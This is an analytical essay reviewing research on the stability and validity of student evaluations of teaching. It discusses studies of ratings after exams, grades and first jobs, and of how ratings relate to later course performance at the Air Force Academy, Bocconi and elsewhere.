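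According to Ledolter, the stability of ratings did not vary systematically with the level of the course or its context. Students usually take introductory courses first, so these tend to have the longest gap between the two ratings within those three years. If agreement had declined steadily with time, it should have been lower for introductory courses. The comparison is indirect, since introductory and advanced courses differ in many other ways, but it gives no reason to think that agreement was about to drop sharply.

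Comparisons over five or ten years, such as Centra's, use ratings from two different groups of people. The evidence on whether individuals change their minds is therefore good for short delays in one applied subject and limited elsewhere. In his 2007 review, Marsh still cited the 1980 paper as the longitudinal study on this point, alongside cross-sectional comparisons of students with alumni. Reviewers often state a conclusion about university teaching in general that is based largely on one group of business graduates from the 1970s. The most informative repeat of the study would follow history or philosophy students for ten years and report the results item by item.

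## Do ratings change after the exam, the grade or the first job?

The California students rated their classes again up to three years later, but they may not have learned much in that time about how useful the classes had been. Other researchers have studied events that give students new information for judging a class. The final exam comes first, often only days after students fill in the usual form.

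### The exam

Frey (1976) surveyed half the students in seven calculus sections in the last week of term, before the final exam, and the other half in the first week of the next term. The two groups' ratings did not differ reliably, so the exam seems not to have raised or lowered students' ratings of their teachers.

The later ratings did correlate more closely with final exam results. One explanation is that some students misjudge how much they have understood until they are tested. Someone who can follow every step of a calculus lecture may discover only in the exam that he can't do an integral on his own. Another explanation is that students who did well felt grateful, and students who did badly blamed the teacher. Either could leave the average unchanged, because higher ratings from pleasantly surprised students could offset lower ratings from disappointed ones.

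Seven sections are very few for this purpose. If Frey compared section averages, as researchers usually do with courses taught in parallel sections, a correlation would have to reach about .75 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Small studies of this kind have also been unreliable. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* (2020), the social psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe, a critic of student ratings, describes a meta-analysis by Uttl and colleagues (2017) of 97 studies of this kind. Extremely high correlations between ratings and learning often came from studies with few sections.

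Lin found a similar pattern in *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation* by varying what students knew before they rated their teacher. One group had taken a midterm exam and seen the results, while the other had no midterm. Both rated the teacher before the final exam, and grades were significantly related to ratings only in the group with a midterm. A long delay cannot explain this difference, since neither group waited until the course was over. This is one of the few studies that varied what students knew about their results while keeping the timing of the ratings the same.

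A correlation that is significant in one group but not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ. With 80 students in each group, for example, a correlation of .25 would be significant and one of .15 would not, but chance could easily produce that difference. Frey's and Lin's findings are in the same direction, though, so students who know their results seem to give ratings more closely tied to those results.

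### Who is in the room

In *Course evaluation*, Carrier, Howard and Miller (1974) studied 385 undergraduates in introductory psychology. Students who came to the last regular class rated the teacher and the course more favourably than those who came only to the final exam. The exam setting itself had little or no effect on ratings, which fits Frey's finding that the average rating did not change.

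A university could easily mistake this difference between people for a change of mind. Suppose that 70 of a class's 100 students come to the last meeting and rate the teacher 4.0 on average, while the 30 who come only to the exam would give an average of 3.4. A survey of all 100 at the exam would then yield 3.82. The exam would seem to have lowered the teacher's rating by almost 0.2 points, even though no student had changed an answer.

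The same effect can change a ranking. A second teacher might also get 4.0 from regular students and 3.4 from absentees, but have only 40 students left by the last class. The two teachers tie in the last week, but at the exam the second averages 3.64 and falls behind. The last-week survey doesn't show the difference because the less satisfied students had already stopped coming. A survey of 861 students that Stroebe cites gives some reason to think this happens, since liking an instructor and attending class had a correlation of .30.

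Splitting a class at random avoids this problem only if researchers start from the whole class list and follow up with students who skip lectures. If a third of one half is absent on the day of the survey, the students who respond are no longer a random sample of the class.

### The grade

Students' ratings of a teacher rise and fall with the grade they expect. Stroebe describes a study by Anderson and colleagues (1975), who asked students in a class what grade they expected and how they rated the teacher, at the end of the first session and again in the last session, before the final exam. Students whose expectations had risen gave higher ratings than before, and those whose expectations had fallen gave substantially lower ones. Clayson and colleagues (2006) found the same pattern between weeks 10 and 16 among 499 students in business courses.

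In both studies, the students did not yet know their final grade. *The DUET Experiment* describes a study at Duke University in which the statistician Valen Johnson also collected ratings after students had received their grades. Students used a website called DUET (Duke Undergraduates Evaluate Teaching) to answer 38 questions about each of their courses. In the autumn of 1998, first-year students rated their courses about ten weeks into term, and they rated the same courses again the following April, more than three months after classes had ended. One question asked what grade they expected or had received, and Johnson could link every answer to the student's transcript.

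Comparing the two surveys could not isolate the effect of the grade, because between them the students had also finished the course, taken the exam and spent most of another term at university. It is more useful to compare how ratings changed among students whose grade was better than they had expected and among those whose grade was worse. Both groups waited equally long, so waiting alone cannot explain a difference between them. Each student also rated several courses at once. If someone expected a B in both chemistry and history but got an A in one and a C in the other, Johnson could compare the changes in that person's two ratings, and differences in generosity between students would not affect the result.

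Johnson calls the impact of grades on students "highly significant", but that judgement covers the whole study, including the part on how students choose courses. Stroebe reports that in that part the odds were 2 to 1 that a student would pick a course with an average grade of A− over one with an average of B. With 11,521 completed course evaluations, even a small effect can be highly significant. The best evidence on the direction of the effect is still the pair of studies on changing expectations, where good news raised ratings and bad news lowered them.

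The Duke students knew that neither their teachers nor the administration would see their individual responses, so they were less likely to be retaliating against a teacher for a grade. Disappointment could still have affected how they remembered the course.

The study had other weaknesses. Only 29 per cent of eligible students took part (35 per cent of first-years), and about half of the participants answered both surveys. Johnson thinks that students with little interest in academic work were under-represented and that grades affect their ratings more, so his estimates of this effect would be too low. But the website also showed average grades in past courses, which may have attracted the students who cared most about grades. He does not settle which of the two mattered more. First-years who looked up past grades after the first survey might also have found that a teacher usually gave higher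 grades than they had received, which could have affected their second rating.

Johnson had planned to run DUET for three years. Faculty members, many of them mathematicians, objected to the publication of their ratings and the grades they gave, and under their pressure the dean asked him to stop after two surveys. As a result, only one intake of first-year students rated their courses both before and after receiving their grades.

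### Bias or better information?

Stroebe takes the link between grades and ratings as a sign of bias, with students rewarding teachers for good grades regardless of how well they teach. But a student who expects a lower grade in week 16 than in week 10 may have noticed that he no longer understands the course. If he is right to hold the teacher partly responsible, his lower rating in week 16 is more accurate than his earlier one.

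Greenwald and Gillmore (1997) tried to separate these explanations by asking about things that have little to do with learning, such as the legibility of the teacher's handwriting and the audibility of the teacher's voice. Within a class, students who expected better grades gave better ratings even on these items. Stroebe argues that everyone in the room heard the same voice, so the expected grade must have coloured the answers. (Perhaps not entirely: people in the front row do hear better, and they may also earn better grades.)

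Changes in grading policy provide more convincing evidence, because they can lower grades without any change in the teaching. In the early 2000s, Wellesley College capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses at B+. Grades fell in the departments that had been lenient, and the share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 per cent. A large state university set a grade ceiling of 2.8 on the four-point scale for introductory business courses and 3.2 for intermediate ones. The stricter ceiling lowered ratings significantly, and the looser one had a much smaller effect. At least part of the link between grades and ratings is therefore a reaction to the grade itself.

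As Stroebe points out, students usually have a good idea of their grade before they receive it, so an end-of-term rating already reflects much of the grade's influence. If a university waited until students knew their results, the actual grade would influence the ratings in place of the expected one.

Waiting would change the ranking of teachers only if students in some classes were more surprised by their results than students in others. For example, a teacher who praised coursework all term and then marked the exam harshly would see their ratings drop more than other teachers would. Such cases were probably uncommon in California, where students gave all their second ratings after receiving their grades and the class averages still correlated at .83 with the first ones.

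### The first job

Critics of end-of-term ratings attach most weight to what students find out at work. The James G. Martin Center's *Evaluating Student-Faculty Evaluations* summarises its authors' own study of this question, published in the journal *Managerial Finance* in June 2011. The study used surveys collected over nine years from a specialised master's programme in business at a large northeastern university. Students answered one survey at the end of each course and another at the end of the programme, and alumni answered a third.

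The authors wanted to know what made people satisfied with a course. They used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with satisfaction when the others are held constant. In outline, the model is

satisfaction = b₀ + b₁ × instructor + b₂ × learning + b₃ × career relevance

where each b after the first is the weight of one factor. At the end of a course the instructor's performance had the largest weight, and career relevance was not a significant factor. By the end of the programme the instructor mattered less, and relevance had become the most important of the three. Among alumni, relevance weighed 58 per cent more than the instructor's performance.

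The paper also states that there was a 56 per cent chance that students at the end of a course thought relevance did not matter at all. This is probably a p-value of .56, which would mean that if relevance truly had no weight, chance alone would produce an apparent weight at least as large 56 per cent of the time. Such a result does not show that the true weight was zero, particularly in a data set that the paper describes as small. The growth in relevance's importance between the surveys may therefore be less dramatic than a rise from no weight to first place.

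Fading memory could account for some of the shift. Alumni remember an instructor less precisely than students who saw the same person last week, and random error in a factor usually shrinks its weight. If the instructor were the only factor in the model, a fall in the reliability of the instructor ratings from .9 to .6 would cut the instructor's weight by a third, even if alumni cared about good teaching as much as ever. Alumni may also have known more precisely how relevant a course had been, which would increase the weight of relevance.

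The new ranking of factors had already appeared when students finished the programme, so job experience after graduation cannot fully explain it. By then the students could compare all their courses, and many were presumably looking for work or thinking about it. Students looking back over a whole degree may be more inclined to ask what each course was for than those who have just left a classroom and have the teacher fresh in mind.

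In a further test, students seemed to recognise which courses were relevant to their careers while still taking them, but did not value that relevance until they had completed their education. This is awkward for Fish, because these students apparently had a fair idea of what a course would do for them but gave it little weight. The literature seminars he has in mind may well be different.

### Rating a teacher and valuing a course

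Judging how well someone taught is different from judging whether the course was worth taking. On the Duke questionnaire, students judged these separately by answering whether they would recommend the course to others and whether they would take another course from the same instructor. A graduate who had an excellent lecturer in a subject she never used might answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and her answer about the instructor might never change.

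The results of the master's programme are therefore compatible with stable ratings of teachers. For example, students might learn equally much in two courses, where course A has an instructor rating of 4.5 and a relevance rating of 3.0, and course B has 3.5 and 4.5. If satisfaction at the end of the course depends on the instructor and not on relevance, students prefer A. With the alumni weights, each point of relevance counts as much as 1.58 points of instructor performance, so B's lead of 1.5 points in relevance is worth about 2.4 points of instructor performance, more than A's lead of one point. They now prefer B, although nobody has changed their opinion of either instructor or of either course's relevance.

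Across a whole programme, the effect could be large. Suppose we leave learning out of the model and assume that instructor quality and relevance vary equally and are uncorrelated, and that end-of-course satisfaction depends only on the instructor. Students' and alumni's satisfaction with the courses would then correlate at only .53, even if the ranking of instructors had not changed. If better instructors tended to teach more relevant courses, with a correlation of .5 between instructor quality and relevance, the figure would rise to .79.

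The California students also took business courses, and their class averages agreed better than that, perhaps because their ratings of instructors depended far more on the teacher than on the course. The small master's study may also exaggerate the shift. Asking a larger group both Duke questions at graduation and again five years later could settle the matter.

The study concludes that universities should not rely too heavily on end-of-term satisfaction to measure teaching effectiveness. Its results do not quite support this for decisions about individual teachers. A lecturer whose department assigns her a required course in an unfashionable subject has little control over how useful graduates find it, and a promotion committee that used alumni satisfaction would partly be judging her on that assignment. The findings are more useful for deciding which courses to offer, and the James G. Martin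 Center article also proposes a council of alumni to advise on the curriculum. A department that can't wait for alumni ratings could ask students about career relevance at the end of each course and give the answers more weight than the students themselves do.

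## Does agreement over time show that the first ratings were right?

Marsh, Centra and Aleamoni count the agreement between early and late ratings as evidence for student ratings. They reason that if students could not recognise good teaching until they had used what they had learned, experience would change their ratings. Since the ratings changed little, they conclude that students judged soundly from the start.

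Agreement over time doesn't show that the first ratings were right, because ratings would also stay the same if students were wrong at the end of term and never found out. If a popular statistics lecturer skips the hard topics, his students may struggle with econometrics two years later but blame the subject, its lecturer or themselves, and still rate the statistics lecturer highly.

Fish claims that end-of-term ratings reward some of the wrong teachers and that students realise this later. A high correlation between early and late ratings is evidence against the second claim but has no bearing on the first. To test the first, researchers need a measure of teaching that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the teacher, and several have used students' performance in later courses.

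### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Students' performance in later courses is hard to interpret at an ordinary university, because students choose their teachers and drop subjects they dislike. If the strongest students sign up with a popular lecturer, they will do well later whatever he teaches them. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The registrar's algorithm spread women evenly across the sections of each course, then recruited male athletes, then everyone else, and assigned students at random within each group. The later courses were compulsory, so even a humanities student with a bad calculus teacher had to take Calculus II and six engineering courses.

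All sections of introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. The professors also marked the exams together, each marking a different question for every student, so a lenient professor had little chance to raise the scores of his own students in particular.

Carrell and West estimated two effects for each calculus professor. One was how much better or worse the professor's students did in introductory calculus than their test scores, school records and other characteristics would predict. The other was the same comparison for later courses that required calculus, such as physics and aeronautics. In outline, the model for a later course is

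later score = student's background + semester + calculus professor + later professor + section effects + chance

Both effects were small. A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's score by about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 0.4 percentage points.

Students of professors with higher student ratings did better in introductory calculus and worse in the later courses. Ratings of how effectively the instructor had helped students learn had a rank correlation of .36 with the professor's effect on performance in calculus and −.31 with the professor's effect on performance in the later courses. The correlations had the same signs for all six questions that Carrell and West report, including the one on how much students had learned.

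The −.31 is less certain than it looks because the estimates for individual professors are very noisy. Results varied about three times as much between sections taught by the same professor as between professors. For a professor with three sections of 20 students, the estimated effect on calculus scores would have a reliability of only about .12. Carrell and West mention a professor who ranked last for follow-on performance but sixth in student ratings, but with estimates this noisy, a single professor's rank is largely luck.

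The estimates of the two effects also depend on each other, because the model uses both sets of grades to predict each effect. This can make the estimates more negatively correlated than the effects themselves. Professors' rankings on the two estimates correlate at −.68, but the model's variances and covariance imply a correlation of only about −.15 between the underlying effects, and the data are too imprecise to show whether it is positive or negative. The rankings may therefore overstate how much the professors who helped most with the calculus exam harmed later performance. Ratings that correlate at .36 with one set of estimates would correlate at about −.24 (.36 × −.68) with the other, which is most of the −.31, even without any further link to later performance.

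An earlier version of the paper, from 2008, covered more subjects. In it, Carrell and West called student ratings "poor predictors" of follow-on achievement. This is a weaker claim than saying the relation is negative, and probably a safer description of the academy as a whole.

### Later grades at Bocconi

The other study with random assignment, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011), followed students who entered Bocconi, a private university in Milan, in 1998. They studied management, economics, or law and management. The university randomly assigned them to classes again for each compulsory course. A student's classmates in mathematics were therefore mostly different from those in private law, which made it possible to separate one teacher's effect from that of the next.

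For each course, Braga and colleagues compared how students from different classes did in their other compulsory courses, in the same term or later. They adjusted for each student's sex, family income, school grades and admission test score. They then removed the differences they could attribute to factors such as class size, classmates' ability, the lecture timetable and the teacher's age or rank. They used the remaining difference as their measure of the teacher's effectiveness, which they calculated for 230 classes.

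On average, the later grades of students taught by the most and least effective teachers of a course differed by 0.23 standard deviations, or about 3 per cent of the average grade. More effective teachers got lower ratings. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective were rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. But teachers whose classes got high grades in the teacher's own course tended to get higher ratings.

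This last result is hard to interpret because teachers at Bocconi usually marked their own students' papers, though a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. Some teachers may have marked generously rather than prepared students well for the exam. The negative result doesn't have this weakness, since it is based on grades that other teachers gave in other courses. For that reason, and because its estimates don't have the mirror-image problem, the Bocconi study is the stronger evidence that less effective teachers can get higher ratings.

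Even so, good results in later courses may not be due to the earlier teacher. A student who learned little from a bad teacher may work harder the following term to catch up, and the bad teacher will then seem effective. Carrell and West raise this possibility too. Braga and colleagues recalculated their measure after allowing for students' grades in all previous courses, and the new estimates were close to the old ones. This makes catching up after a bad grade a less likely explanation, but it does not account for students who passed comfortably, realised they had understood little and studied harder anyway.

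Braga and colleagues explain the negative relation by the effort that good teaching demands of students. In their model, students rate a course by how they felt about taking it, and weaker students find the work more unpleasant. Classes with stronger students should therefore give ratings more in line with the teacher's effectiveness, and they did. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which shows that mood affects ratings but only indirectly supports the idea that hard work lowers them.

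### How general is the pattern?

Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed the research on college students and found that the relationship between ratings and learning depended on when researchers measured learning. In studies that used tests at the end of a course, students of highly rated teachers scored slightly higher. The average correlation between overall ratings and test results ranged from .13 to .43 in the meta-analyses they cite. In the Air Force and Bocconi studies, students of lower-rated teachers did better in later courses.

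Three other studies in the review found that ratings did not predict later performance in either direction. Students in these studies were not randomly assigned to teachers and could avoid the follow-on courses, so the results may reflect who chose which teacher. Together, the five studies give good reason to doubt that high ratings indicate lasting learning, but weaker evidence that high ratings indicate less lasting learning.

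A later study from another military college partly contradicts the pattern. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, used United States Naval Academy records from 1997 to 2017. Students could not choose their first-semester instructors, and some courses had a common exam, set and marked by a group of staff who did not decide the final course grade. The researchers could therefore separate instructors who raised exam scores from those who simply gave easier course grades. Instructors who raised exam scores also improved their students' results in the next course, the reverse of the Air Force ranking. Easy graders considerably harmed their students' later results.

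Insler and colleagues used ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students also score how difficult an instructor is. Students of instructors with higher overall ratings did worse in the next course. After the researchers controlled for difficulty, however, higher ratings were associated with better later results.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that instructors differ in skill and in easiness, that the two are unrelated and vary equally, and that

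rating = skill + easiness

later performance = skill − 2 × easiness

Among instructors who are equally easy, the more skilful get better ratings and their students perform better later. But across all instructors, ratings and later performance correlate at about −.32, because easiness raises ratings and harms later performance more than skill improves it. The students in this example recognise skill perfectly well but mistakenly give credit for easiness too. A committee that knew how demanding each course was could correct for this.

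The website's ratings come from volunteers, who probably have stronger opinions than most students. Insler and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings correlated at more than .60 with universities' own ratings, so the website's ratings are a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

Other results are more favourable to student ratings. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos conclude in *Professor Qualities and Student Achievement* that ratings "perform well in measuring instructor influences on students", while an instructor's rank and salary do not. Their outcomes included interest in the subject as well as grades. Braga and colleagues object that, without random assignment, the study can't fully rule out better students choosing better professors.

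At a large public research university, Blanchard and Zhu (2019) found that students who said they had learned more gave higher ratings. Students' estimates of their own learning may contain the same error as their ratings, so this is weaker support than it seems. At the Air Force Academy, the professors whose students reported learning the most were among those whose students did worse later.

### Difficulty, and what later grades leave out

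Nobody has shown what the more effective teachers did differently. Kornell and Hausman suggest that these teachers created "desirable difficulties", psychologists' term for obstacles that slow learners down at first but help them remember. For example, students who mix several types of mathematics problem do worse on the problem set than students who practise one type at a time, but better on a later test. Learners tend to consider such methods counterproductive, so a teacher who uses them might get lower ratings.

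Most of this research covers minutes or days rather than whole degrees, and Kornell and Hausman present its application to the two studies as a hypothesis. They also describe a biology course which suggests that a teacher can make a course harder in a useful way without becoming less popular. Its teachers reorganised the material and added daily quizzes and group problem-solving, after which exam results improved. Students found the course more challenging and gave the instructor higher ratings.

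Carrell and West offer another guess, that less experienced professors kept closely to the material for the exam while experienced ones taught more broadly. Students of associate and full professors did worse in introductory calculus than students of lecturers, but better afterwards. All the academy's professors saw the common exam in advance, so they could have taught to it. In most university courses, a teacher who covers extra material can put it in the exam, so the conflict between teaching broadly and preparing students for the exam might be smaller. But Kornell and Hausman cite a study by Weinberg and colleagues (2009) of courses where teachers set their own exams. Ratings still didn't predict later performance once the researchers allowed for grades in the first course.

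Raising later grades is also only one aim of teaching. A lecturer may persuade students to major in a subject, or teach a literature course that leads to no further course. Such a teacher could deserve high ratings and have no measurable effect on later grades. Compulsory sequences make effects on later grades easier to measure, but they leave out much of what Fish had in mind. Two of the three randomised settings are military colleges, and the third study followed a single intake at a selective business school.

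Kornell and Hausman would keep student ratings despite the negative results. They compare the ratings to essay grades from a teacher who grades so badly that better essays get slightly lower marks. Abolishing the grades would be fairer in one sense, but students would put less work into their essays. Similarly, professors who know that students will rate them may prepare better and answer more questions, even if the ratings rank them wrongly. No one knows whether this benefit outweighs the temptation to make courses easy, and Kornell and Hausman call for an experiment comparing teachers with and without ratings.

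### Later opinions and later grades

Each line of research provides only part of the evidence needed to test Fish's objection fully. Marsh and Overall compared students' early and late opinions of the same classes, while Carrell and West, and Braga and colleagues, compared early opinions with later performance. Their results do not contradict each other, because ratings can stay the same over time and still be wrong. A full test would measure end-of-term ratings, retrospective ratings and follow-on performance for the same teachers, which none of these studies did.

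Combining their figures does limit what a full test could find. If early and late ratings correlate at r, and early ratings correlate at v with follow-on performance, then the correlation between late ratings and follow-on performance must lie between

r × v − √((1 − r²)(1 − v²)) and r × v + √((1 − r²)(1 − v²))

If r is .83, the Californian figure, and v is −.31, the Air Force figure, the range is about −.79 to .27, so graduates could have corrected part of their error, kept it or made it worse. If v were −.5, roughly the strength of the relation at Bocconi, the upper limit would be only about .07.

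So if teachers somewhere had both the Californian stability and the negative relation with later performance, delayed ratings could not be a good guide to follow-on performance either. A high correlation over time would then count against the hope that students eventually see which teachers prepared them well. This conclusion is only conditional, because the figures come from different universities and the −.31 is uncertain. If v were zero, the range would be −.56 to .56, so delayed ratings could be considerably better than early ones.

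What students learn between the first and later ratings also matters. Frey's calculus ratings followed exam results more closely when students gave them after the exam. If professors who raise exam scores really prepare students less well for later courses, as the Air Force ranking suggests, ratings given after the exam could have been a poorer guide to how students would do in the next course. At the Naval Academy, where exam gains carried over, such ratings would more likely have been a better guide.

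Bocconi would be a good place to run the full test. It already surveys its graduates between a year and eighteen months after they leave, and Braga and colleagues matched replies from almost 60 per cent of the students they studied to the university's records. The survey covers jobs and pay. If graduates also rated the teachers of their compulsory courses, researchers could compare those ratings with the average class ratings from the end of term and with the later grades of each teacher's randomly assigned students.

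## Why did the passing of years change so little?

A class's average rating of its teacher will change over the years only if several things happen. The students' first opinion must have been wrong or incomplete, and they must later learn something that reveals this. The questionnaire must ask about what they learned, and they must answer from what they now know instead of repeating their earlier opinion. Enough of them must also change their minds in the same direction. Any of these steps can fail, so the stability of ratings has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

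### Were students right the first time?

Marsh, Centra and Aleamoni favour the simplest explanation, that students judged well at the end of term and later experience gave them nothing to correct. If so, teachers with high ratings should be the ones whose students learn most, and telling students how much they learned should not change their ratings. The modest positive correlations between ratings and exam results fit this account, but the negative links between ratings and students' performance in follow-on courses at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi do not.

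A student can also be right about how well a lecturer organised the material but wrong about how much she learned from it. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested students' sense of their own learning in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course in half. For a class on static equilibrium, one half listened to a fluent lecture, while the other tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The halves swapped methods for the next class, on fluids. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, the 149 students reported how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

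Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen student from the active class would outscore a randomly chosen student from the lecture about 63 times in 100, but the student from the lecture would feel they had learned more about 65 times in 100. Students also thought the teaching was better in the lectures, although the same two instructors used both methods.

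The smoothness of the lectures seems to have misled them. In interviews, 15 of 17 students found the active classes disjointed by comparison. Students who rated the instructor as effective, which they mostly took to mean clear, organised and fluent, reported about half a standard deviation more learning. Once the researchers allowed for this, the teaching method no longer made a significant difference to the feeling of learning. (This is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, since a student who enjoyed a class may give high marks on both questions.)

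Unlike the Harvard students, medical students in a randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. The Harvard results give this some support, because the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. A survey of whole courses, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, is closer to the main Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. Other differences between the courses may explain that gap.

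So accuracy can't be the whole explanation, at least for what beginners say about their own learning. But the Harvard test came minutes after a single class. Over a whole term, assignments and exams give students more chances to notice that they understood less than they thought.

### How would a graduate find out?

A Harvard student who left the lecture feeling well taught would have had to see the test results from both rooms to discover the mistake. Graduates rarely see such comparisons. Someone who took statistics with one professor never learns how she would have done with another. If she is good at regression five years later, she may have learned it from that course, a later one, a patient colleague or a manual.

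Unlike most graduates, the Harvard students had experienced both methods within two consecutive classes. They still preferred the lecture, so trying the alternative was not enough to make them favor it without a comparison of the results.

Even a university with complete records can find it hard to tell which teachers get better results. At the Air Force Academy, estimating one calculus professor's effect on calculus scores with a reliability of .70 would take about 51 sections of 20 students. A graduate can judge only from her own case and what she hears from friends.

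If ratings are stable because students lack new information, they should change little when only time passes and change more when students get clear information they can connect with the course. The evidence roughly fits. The California ratings changed little in up to three years, while other ratings changed with expected grades within a single term, and Frey's calculus ratings followed exam results more closely when students gave them after the exam. But most of the new information in the shorter studies was about students' own grades, and students were partly reacting to the grade rather than the teaching. These studies show that information can change ratings faster than years do, but not that it makes them more accurate.

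Some evidence also suggests that an explanation can change students' minds about teaching. Near the start of another physics course that used the active method, an instructor spent 20 minutes on the evidence for it and on how misleading a feeling of learning can be. Deslauriers and colleagues report that, at the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their feelings about the method's effectiveness had improved significantly, and about 75 per cent said the presentation had helped them feel more favourably towards the method. The course had no comparison group without the presentation, so some of these students might have changed their minds anyway after a semester of active classes. Others may have said what they thought the instructor hoped to hear.

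The researchers also showed the Harvard results to the 17 students they interviewed, and 14 said that seeing them would affect how they studied. This was a stated intention rather than a new rating of the two classes, but it suggests that many students are willing to reconsider a method once they see a comparison they could not have made themselves.

This is a reason to expect delay alone to change ratings little. As the years pass, students remember a course less well, which makes their answers noisier but does not raise the confusing teacher's ratings relative to the showman's. Their order would reverse only if students found out something about what each teacher's course did for them.

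### What do the forms ask?

A graduate who has made such a discovery can report it only if the rating form has a question about it. Most questions on rating forms are about what the teacher did. Marsh compares SEEQ with twenty categories of good teaching that Feldman drew up from students' descriptions of superior teachers. Only one of the twenty, "perceived outcome/impact", is plainly about results. Most of the others concern qualities such as clarity, fairness, preparation and availability. A graduate who uses accounting every day knows no more about whether her accounting teacher welcomed questions than one who has never needed it.

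Marsh describes an unresolved controversy over whether the forms measure effective teaching or only behaviour that usually accompanies it. If they measure only the behaviour, students can describe a teacher correctly twice, years apart, and the ratings can still fail to reflect how much the students learned. In 2007, before the Air Force and Bocconi papers appeared, he saw little or no systematic evidence that any of the usual groups of items was associated with less effective teaching.

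If this explanation is right, answers about the teacher's conduct should hardly change over the years, and answers about worth should change more. The shift towards career relevance in the business master's programme fits this prediction, because it appeared in satisfaction with courses. The California correlation of .83 can't test the prediction, because it covers the ratings as a whole. Comparing the overall rating with the specific items would help. Marsh notes that overall ratings may be more sensitive to mood and context. If so, they should be less stable over the years than answers about the teacher's explanations or marking.

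### First impressions that last

Graduates may be recalling their old opinion of a teacher rather than forming a new one. People often remember that a film was good long after they have forgotten most of the plot, and graduates may remember a good teacher in the same way. Their second rating would then agree with their first because both are based on the same opinion. If this is common, we would expect students to form their opinion early and keep it even as they forget the details behind it.

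To test how much opinions change during a course, researchers could ask students to rate a teacher after the second class and again near the end of term. Suppose, for illustration, that individual students' two ratings correlated at .60, about the same as the .59 between end-of-term and retrospective ratings in California. Opinions would then have shifted about as much within one term as in the one to three years afterwards. This would fit the idea that students revise their opinion of a teacher mainly while they are still taking the course. The early ratings would still account for only 36 per cent of the variation in the later ones, so later classes could matter a good deal.

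Strangers can predict student ratings from less than a minute of silent video. For *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) took three ten-second clips from a videotaped class by each of 13 graduate-student teachers. Nine undergraduates watched the clips without sound and scored each teacher on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and competence. The combined score correlated at .76 with the end-of-term ratings from the teachers' own students. Teachers who fidgeted with their hands tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −.70). Physical attractiveness had a weaker correlation with ratings, .32, which fell to .14 after adjusting for the teacher's manner.

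When other undergraduates saw shorter clips, the correlation was .44 with five-second clips and .71 with two-second ones. The difference was not significant, and people are unlikely to judge better from less, so the exact figures mean little. With 13 teachers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the .76 correlation runs from about .36 to .92. The university's teaching centre had also chosen teachers with a wide range of ratings, which tends to raise a correlation. In *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal used a larger sample of 67 courses and filmed professors in several situations, including the first class of the course. Nine-second clips again predicted the end-of-course ratings.

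These results show that much of what ratings reflect is visible within seconds, but they don't show that students cling to a first impression. The strangers had no earlier opinion of the teachers. A teacher who is lively in week two is usually lively in week twelve, so students who judged afresh every week could give much the same rating each time. To test whether ratings stay the same because first impressions last or because the teaching is steady, researchers would need courses in which the teaching changed halfway through, or in which one teacher replaced another without the students knowing whose early classes would later be used for comparison.

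Ambady and Rosenthal took the strangers' success as a sign of accuracy. They accepted student ratings as a measure of effectiveness partly because, according to earlier research, the ratings change little as students get older and reflect. They also wrote that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be the best criterion, though such data are hard to get. This caution matters because strangers, students and graduates may all be responding to the same confident manner in a teacher.

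Some evidence suggests that students store more than a single overall verdict on a teacher. Marsh reports that when an instructor gives the same course again, the pattern of the ratings tends to recur as well as their general level. For example, two different classes may both rate a teacher as well organised but unenthusiastic. If students had only an overall verdict to go on, they would rate a teacher about equally on everything. These were end-of-term ratings, though, and graduates may have forgotten some of the distinctions.

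### Filling the gaps in memory

Graduates answer questions about details that they have probably forgotten. Kishor (1995), in *The Effect of Implicit Theories on Raters' Inference in Performance Judgment*, shows how readily people give ratings without relevant information. He gave 219 students a paragraph about a fictional Professor P, who sets weekly assignments, returns them with comments, summarises the key ideas at the end of every class and follows the course outline quite rigidly. The students then rated P on ten items, but the paragraph contained nothing relevant to six of them, including P's enthusiasm, command of the subject and attention to individual differences. The students could leave items blank, yet only 2 per cent of the answers were missing.

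Kishor thinks the students relied on an implicit theory of good teaching, a set of beliefs about which qualities go together. For example, they may assume that a teacher who comments on every paper is dependable, and that a dependable teacher pays attention to individual students. One statistical model assumed that students inferred P's character from the behaviour they had read about, then used that character to infer other behaviour. It fitted their answers better than a model that left out the influence of character on the inferred behaviour. Kishor suggests that ratings may be stable over time because these theories are stable. He also expects the theories to have more influence the more a rating depends on memory, so they should matter more after three years than in the last week of term.

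The experiment is less conclusive about how much students share a theory. The strongest correlation between any two items was .39, and the students disagreed most about P's interaction with students, which the paragraph left out. If each student has a somewhat different theory and keeps it for years, that could help explain why individuals were much more consistent with themselves than with their classmates.

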